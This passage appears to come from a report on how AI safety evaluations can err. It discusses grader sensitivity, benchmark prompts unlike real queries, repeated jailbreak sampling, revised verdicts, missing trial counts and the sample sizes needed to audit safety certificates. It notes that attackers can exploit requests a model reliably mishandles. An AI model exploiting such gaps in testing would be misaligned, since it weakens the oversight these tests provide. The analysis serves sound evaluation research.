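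*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that a material share of those verdicts were wrong. Such errors lead to false certificates. But evaluators need the grader's sensitivity, the share of real successes it catches, and this also depends on how many successes it recorded. Suppose 10 per cent of recorded failures were really successes and all recorded successes were genuine. If the benchmark recorded successes in half of all runs, the grader caught 91 per cent of real successes. If it recorded successes in only 5 per cent of runs, the grader caught 34 per cent.

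Test inputs may also differ from what a model meets in use. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. This is weak evidence about attackers, whose prompts may look much more like the benchmarks. However, without some assumption that links the test to real use, a test that finds no harm places no limit on how often harm occurs in real use.

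Testing each prompt only once also overstates a model's reliability, according to *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025). Repeated sampling on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, indicated a 90 per cent probability that the tested model handled at least one request safely less than 2 per cent of the time. An attacker who found such a request would succeed on nearly every attempt, regardless of the model's average score.

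### Verdicts that later changed

Developers and evaluators have revised some published results, as METR did with its time horizons and OpenAI did with Astra. Of the revisions described so far, only Anthropic's reversal on automated research withdrew a conclusion that a threshold had not been met. Mowshowitz reported that reversal, which did not result from a retest that exposed an error.

These cases do not show how often certificates are false in practice. To estimate that, someone would have to count all the certificates issued and check a random sample of them with a better test. Precaution makes this harder, because when a developer treats a model as High without settling the question, nobody learns whether a certificate would have been true.

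Published figures seldom give enough detail to estimate how often a test would be wrong. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials, and none that described how the trials depended on each other. For instance, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so the rate that users would experience is unknown. Kaur adds that developers routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, yet almost never report how often their tests detect it. That figure would be the most direct evidence of how many dangers a test misses.

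Brundage (2026) and his co-authors argue more broadly that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses an established method for assessing safety arguments to decide how much confidence to place in the claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Such a method can make doubts about the assumptions explicit, but it cannot show how often the tests would be wrong.

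Retesting would reveal some false certificates, if evaluators read the results with care. Suppose 2 per cent of certificates are false, and a regulator retests every certified model with the 181-trial test. About 95 per cent of the dangerous models would lose their certificates, but so would nearly 4 per cent of the safe ones. Because safe models are far more numerous, almost two thirds of the withdrawn certificates would belong to them. The number of withdrawn certificates can therefore greatly exceed the number of false ones.

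Retesting can undercount a test's errors. A retest that uses the same tasks, tools and grader finds only the errors that came from chance, so it has to include better elicitation and human scoring.

Even with a perfect retest, it would take time to estimate usefully how often certificates are false. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent are false, a regulator would have to check 59 certificates and find no errors. A developer that issues 15 a year would need about four years to produce that many, and by then its models, tasks and tools would have changed. A fault common to all its tests could also have made many of the certificates false at once.
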